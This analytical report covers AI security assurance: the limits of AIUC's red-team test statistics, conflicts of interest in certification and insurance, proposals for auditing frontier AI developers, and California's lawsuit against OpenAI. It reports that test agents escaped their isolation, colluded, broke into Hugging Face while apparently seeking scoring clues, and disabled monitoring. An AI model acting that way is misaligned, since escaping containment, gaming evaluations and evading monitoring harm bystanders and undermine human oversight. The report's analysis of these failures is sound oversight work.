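This falls to 5% when p is about 0.33%. If the true failure rate were any higher, 900 tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 0.33% the 95% upper limit, and a simple rule gives nearly the same answer:

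**Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests = 3 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.33%**

At that rate, 10,000 similar hostile inputs would cause about 33 failures. The true rate could be much lower, but the tests wouldn't prove it. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.15%, or 15 failures in 10,000.

The upper limit for any one kind of attack is higher, because the 900 tests cover several kinds. If 150 of them involved prompt injection, the upper limit for prompt injection would be 3 ÷ 150, or 2%, which is 200 failures in 10,000.

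The tests may not be independent either. Mindgard says AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many versions of the same attacks, such as one prompt injection in several languages. If the 900 tests were 30 versions of each of 30 attacks, and all versions of an attack succeeded or failed together, the agent would have passed only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

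In the process Fin describes, the vendor fixes the weaknesses found in testing before it receives the final report. This makes the agent safer. But if AIUC then repeats the same attacks and they all fail, the result shows that the repairs worked and provides little evidence about attacks nobody has tried.

Even with 900 independent tests, the calculation holds only if criminals choose their attacks the way AIUC does. Attackers can change their text until something works, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had done well on fixed tests. Running more fixed tests therefore can't establish an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

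The calculation also applies only to the agent that AIUC tested. AIUC lists changes that should lead a financial company to reassess an agent, including a new model version, different standing instructions, extra tools, wider permissions and a longer memory. If the vendor switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, customers could use an untested combination for almost three months. A careful vendor would rerun the tests before release, and the insurer can require this in the contract.

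### Does the insurance keep AIUC honest?

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and arranges insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step.

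AIUC's founders answer that insurance corrects the incentive, because they lose money if certified agents cause damage. An ordinary SOC 2 auditor has no such stake. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an independent article in AI Frontiers, similarly argues for compulsory liability insurance because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments.

How well this works for AIUC depends on who pays the claims. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, bought the first policy. It covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Mindgard reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner company issues the policy and pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may rise if claims are low.

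A hypothetical policy shows the difference. AIUC charges $50,000 for certification, and the vendor pays a $100,000 premium. AIUC's commission is $15,000, plus a $10,000 bonus if there is no claim. The agent is weak and has a 20% chance of causing a $1 million claim. Before AIUC's own costs, the expected results of certifying and insuring it are:

**AIUC: 50,000 + 15,000 + 0.8 × 10,000 = $73,000 gain**

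**Carrier: 100,000 − 15,000 − 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 1,000,000 = $123,000 loss**

The insurance carrier has a strong reason to want strict tests, while AIUC loses only its bonus if a claim occurs. Their interests are closer over several years, because a carrier that keeps losing money will raise its prices or end the partnership. That threat is probably AIUC's best incentive to be strict, and it works better if the carrier examines the test results itself.

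The insurance also gives AIUC little reason to worry about uninsured agents. Vendors can buy the certificate without a policy, and a policy that excludes some kinds of harm creates no incentive to test for those harms. AIUC could publish how many certified agents have insurance and what the policies exclude.

AIUC's control over its auditors is a separate weakness that insurance doesn't remove. ANAB, which can withdraw an ISO 42001 certifier's accreditation, doesn't sell ISO 42001 certificates. AIUC both earns money from certificates and decides who may audit for them, so an auditor that fails too many vendors could displease AIUC as well as its own clients. AIUC also helps vendors prepare for certification, so its staff may later test safeguards they helped design. No outside body appears to repeat a sample of AIUC's tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

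AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its public STAR registry can display their AIUC-1 certification there. The Alliance contributed to the standard, so the listing is not an independent endorsement.

Claims data would be the best evidence on whether the certificate reduces losses, but neither AIUC nor its partners seem to have published any. AIUC has proposed a good format for such data, in which financial companies would record what failed in each AI incident, what harm followed, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. If AIUC published its own claims and quarterly test failures this way, researchers could check whether agents that did well in tests later caused fewer losses. They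 would still need to compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones to estimate the certificate's effect.

### Auditing the companies that build the models

AIUC-1 covers the vendor's agent, which is often built on another company's model. The insurer may want to know whether that company keeps customers' data out of its training, or how well it protects the data from theft. The insurer can't learn either by testing the agent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent auditors examine model developers with access to their internal information.

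In this proposal, "frontier" models are those no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including AI systems used only internally, because testing one model can miss risks from staff decisions or poorly protected computers.

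The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
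| AAL-3 | Broader checks that take less for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | No |

A higher level therefore means that the audit is more reliable, not that the company is safer. Common Criteria's assurance levels work in a similar way, and buyers could easily misread both.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This may include access to the model's internal workings, training records, information on how the company uses its computing power, internal safety decisions, and interviews with staff. For example, OpenAI states that it does not train models on business customers' data by default. At a low level, an auditor might rely on OpenAI's description of its data systems. With more access, the auditor could trace data from business accounts and compare it with the training records. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need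 to be sure that OpenAI had disclosed every training run.

Developers have good reason to limit this access, because a leaked model or list of security weaknesses could do great harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices and under strict confidentiality agreements. Auditors would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The insurer would then have to trust that the summary is fair.

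How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it can change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A major release or serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of the company's API. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An ISO 42001 certificate, by comparison, can remain valid while a company releases many new models.

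They also try to avoid the problems that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and researchers would look for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These are sensible rules, but the proposal rests on comparisons with other industries. Nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce harm from AI. Some of the proposal's many authors, including two who work for AIUC, would benefit from more auditing.

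Even the less demanding audits need better methods. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Among the things the field still has to develop, the group ranked protocols and tools for auditing the security of AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Three of the lead researchers work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclosed this, and reviewers without a financial interest checked whether it had influenced the recommendations.

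The same group's second-ranked option for cost-effectiveness was a common specification for the most demanding simulated attacks on AI systems. This would let an outside body check AIUC's tests against a standard that AIUC did not write.

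## California's suit against OpenAI and the law on false security claims

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI systems that developers use only internally. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate and that it had misled the public about them.

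### The July break-in and OpenAI's certificates

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mostly seemed to be looking for clues about how the test was scored.

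OpenAI's technical report says the company had disabled some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

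Neither the badges on OpenAI's security page nor its FedRAMP authorisation appears to cover keeping experimental agents contained. The ISO 27001 certificate covers only commercial products. An ISO 42001 auditor could in principle look at how a company tests unreleased models, but OpenAI's public compliance list includes no research systems.

The audit period for the latest SOC 2 report also ended on 30 June, about a week before the tests began. The report probably wouldn't have covered the tests even if they had begun earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May, within the audit period, but an auditor examining the controls around ChatGPT Enterprise would have had no reason to look at those agents.

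All of OpenAI's security certifications could therefore have been accurate in July. They are meant for OpenAI's customers, whose data OpenAI says was unaffected. Hugging Face was a bystander, and none of the certifications gave it any information about the risk from OpenAI's research.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Prosecutors have more often used public nuisance law against things like pollution.

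Bonta alleges several failures in OpenAI's safeguards:

- OpenAI left out or removed protections that it builds into its released models.
- It tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI has confirmed the first point, at least for this test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, supports the third, reporting that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs. This is relevant to Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The two sides may disagree about the last point, since OpenAI's technical report has a section on how the company "detected the unexpected model behavior".

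Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, closed environments secure enough to prevent the models from causing damage outside. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and he cites its admission in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

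Bonta also says OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The disclosure was misleading if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, but the case for deception is weaker if it presented them as examples or used a narrower definition of an incident.

### What the state wants from OpenAI

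Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be:

**80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000**

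This amount is trivial for OpenAI. Misleading statements could cost it far more, because a court may count each communication as a separate violation. California courts did this in a case over pelvic mesh implants, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million for misleading marketing. The deception claims could therefore cost OpenAI more than the claims over weak safeguards, even though the weak safeguards caused the damage at Hugging Face.

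An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more for security than either sum. OpenAI had already made some changes before California sued. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes an 18 August update in which OpenAI said it had paused some work and introduced stricter isolation and continuous security testing. The court would have to decide whether these changes were enough.

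### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations, and published a technical report and an independent report (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The independent report can't be used to judge the allegation about safeguards, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the METR investigation. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, and OpenAI deserves credit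 for letting outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

### Weak safeguards and false statements

Having poor safeguards is different from making false claims about them. For example, a developer that tests dangerous AI models on an open network and says so publicly may be creating a nuisance, but it hasn't deceived anyone. A developer that keeps its models on an isolated network but advertises round-the-clock human monitoring, when the monitoring stops at weekends, has made a false statement even if no model ever escapes.

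The two claims also need different evidence. For the safeguards claim, the court would look at what OpenAI knew about the danger and what it could reasonably have done. For the deception claim, it would compare OpenAI's statements with its practices at the time.

OpenAI argues that every lab has the same problem. That may help it against the first claim, because if other labs share the problem, there was probably no easy solution. It is no defence to the second claim, because a company that can't reliably contain its models can still avoid saying that it does.

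OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident. This should reassure customers, but it could also help California by suggesting that OpenAI had a suitable protection and didn't use it. OpenAI had a reasonable basis for leaving out a filter that blocks hacking, since it would defeat the purpose of a hacking test. But a monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have affected the results, so the court may ask why OpenAI didn't run one that worked.

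### Who can sue, and what they have to prove

The main American laws against false security claims protect different parties. The table compares the laws at issue in the California suit, the Federal Trade Commission's current inquiries and three earlier cases.

| Law | Example | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California unfair competition | OpenAI | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; others only if they lost money or property |
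| Public nuisance | OpenAI | The defendant caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | Mainly public authorities |
| FTC Act | Inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | A practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, or caused substantial harm that they couldn't avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh | Only the FTC |
| Criminal fraud | Former Accenture employee | The defendant intended to defraud, beyond reasonable doubt | Federal prosecutors |
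| False Claims Act | Illumina | The defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false claim for government money, on a point that mattered to payment | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf |
| Securities fraud | SolarWinds | The defendant knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or investors who lost money |

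California's law is one of the easier ones for a state to use against a misleading statement, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Four days before Bonta sued, four campaign groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, these private plaintiffs will have to show that they lost money or property themselves, and they can't collect civil penalties.

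Other states have put pressure on OpenAI but have not sued over the break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states seeking more information about it.

An insurer that bought OpenAI's products because of a false security claim would more likely sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. It would have to prove a loss, and software contracts usually cap how much a customer can recover.

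### The FTC's inquiries

In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

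The FTC can subpoena a company without accusing it of wrongdoing, and it may close an inquiry without bringing a case. If it does bring one, it can pursue weak safeguards as unfair and false assurances as deceptive. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of either kind. It usually obtains an order lasting many years, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Three earlier cases

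The Justice Department indicted a former Accenture manager in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that between 2020 and 2021 she told federal agencies that a cloud platform had the controls that FedRAMP and the Defense Department require when it did not, and that she hid its weaknesses from outside assessors. She has pleaded not guilty to charges of fraud and obstructing a federal audit. Accenture says it reported the matter to the government itself after an internal review.

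The charges show why a poor security assurance will rarely lead to criminal liability, because prosecutors must prove what one person knew and intended. Microsoft did not give FedRAMP detailed diagrams of GCC High, which left reviewers unsure about the product's security, but that is very different from knowingly lying to them.

The False Claims Act is easier to use because it covers reckless false claims as well as deliberate ones. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over products it had sold to federal agencies. The Justice Department alleged that the machines' software had security weaknesses, that Illumina lacked an adequate product security programme, and that it had falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards, including ISO standards. Illumina did not admit liability.

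The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. An agency therefore doesn't have to wait for a breach, which may come years later or never be discovered. A former Illumina employee started the case and received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. Such rewards give people inside a company a strong reason to report problems that its customers can't see. This kind of case works only for sales involving government money, so it would not help a private insurer.

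SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian state hackers hid malicious code in one of its updates, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security in 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's defences.

In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue its claims about a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. The statement described strong passwords and tight control over who could access systems, and the SEC alleged that employees knew this was untrue. The judge rejected claims based on more general boasts in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as *puffery*, the legal term for statements too vague for investors to rely on.

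The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The 2024 ruling still shows which security claims carry legal risk. California courts make a similar distinction under the Unfair Competition Law. In a 2003 case about satellite television, a court treated a claim of "crystal clear" pictures as puffery but let a claim about the number of channels proceed.

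On that basis, OpenAI's promise that its platforms are "built with your security and privacy in mind" would be hard to challenge. Its statement that it does not train models on business customers' data by default would be much easier to challenge if it were false. The same applies to a security page that lists a penetration test nobody had done, and DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform produced such pages. California's case over sandboxes and monitoring may depend on how specific OpenAI's statements were.

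### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

All these American cases except the nuisance claim depend heavily on what the company said. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on manufacturers regardless of what they advertise. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks during design, ship products without known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also check components from other suppliers, which is relevant to attacks like the one on LiteLLM.

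Under the law as adopted, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market. Most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The law also requires a conformity assessment, in which a manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements, before the product can carry the CE mark and be sold in the EU. By contrast, a company that loses an ISO 27001 certificate can usually go on selling. If the manufacturer follows an approved European standard, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still investigate the product, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

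Most manufacturers may do the assessment themselves. Some products with greater risks, such as firewalls and hypervisors, need an outside assessor. Home virtual assistants are in a middle group, whose manufacturers may assess their own products only if they follow an approved standard or scheme. The law doesn't remove the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied, because manufacturers choose and pay outside assessors here too.

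Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI product depends on how the company supplies it. If the insurer installs a claims assistant as an app, the law covers the app, and it also covers the maker's remote servers if the app can't perform one of its functions without them. If staff use the assistant only through a web browser, it is probably a hosted service outside the law, although other EU rules apply to cloud providers. For AI systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements generally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too.

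The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have prevented the July break-in, even if all its duties had been in force and OpenAI had been testing in Europe. The law regulates products that companies sell, and OpenAI had not put the main model on the market.

A separate EU directive makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would help a policyholder more than the insurer.

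### Better security or vaguer claims

A company that faces liability for a false security claim can improve its security or stop making specific claims, and which is more profitable depends on the costs and risks. A hypothetical vendor gains $2 million by advertising a specific protection instead of making a vague promise. There is a 5% chance that somebody will prove the claim false, which would cost the vendor $50 million. Spending $1 million to improve the protection would cut that chance to 1%.

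| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Keep the claim and change nothing | 2 − 0.05 × 50 = $0.5 million loss |
| Keep the claim and improve the protection | 2 − 1 − 0.01 × 50 = $0.5 million gain |
| Make a vague claim | $0 |

The vendor improves its security. If the improvement cost $2 million, the vendor would do better to make a vague claim instead, and the threat of liability would make its marketing less informative without making anyone safer. Customers can change this by refusing to buy without a specific commitment, because the vendor would then lose more by being vague.

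Research on other kinds of disclosure gives some reason for optimism. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that when American companies described their risks to investors voluntarily, those at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risks and wrote about them more readably. But the incentives differ for security claims, because these expose a company to lawsuits, while risk warnings protect it from them.

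*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 privacy policies from before and after Europe's data protection law took effect. The policies became longer and, on average, more specific, although some covered more subjects in vaguer terms. The law requires companies to explain particular practices, but nothing similar requires vendors to replace vague security slogans with precise ones.

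There is less evidence on security itself. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about breaches. The researchers estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Some of that reduction may have come from customers protecting themselves after being warned, rather than from companies improving their defences. No study seems to have measured whether lawsuits over false security claims lead to fewer breaches.

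OpenAI's changes since July can't settle the question either. It announced stricter controls in August, before Bonta announced his investigation in September, so the lawsuit didn't cause them. OpenAI may have expected legal trouble, but the break-in and the publicity were reason enough to act.

Liability can also discourage openness. Bonta uses OpenAI's published research and its admission about disabled monitoring as evidence against it, and he would have had less evidence if the company had published neither. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own report might discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. A legal duty to report serious incidents, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, reduces this problem because a company can't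 avoid scrutiny by staying silent.
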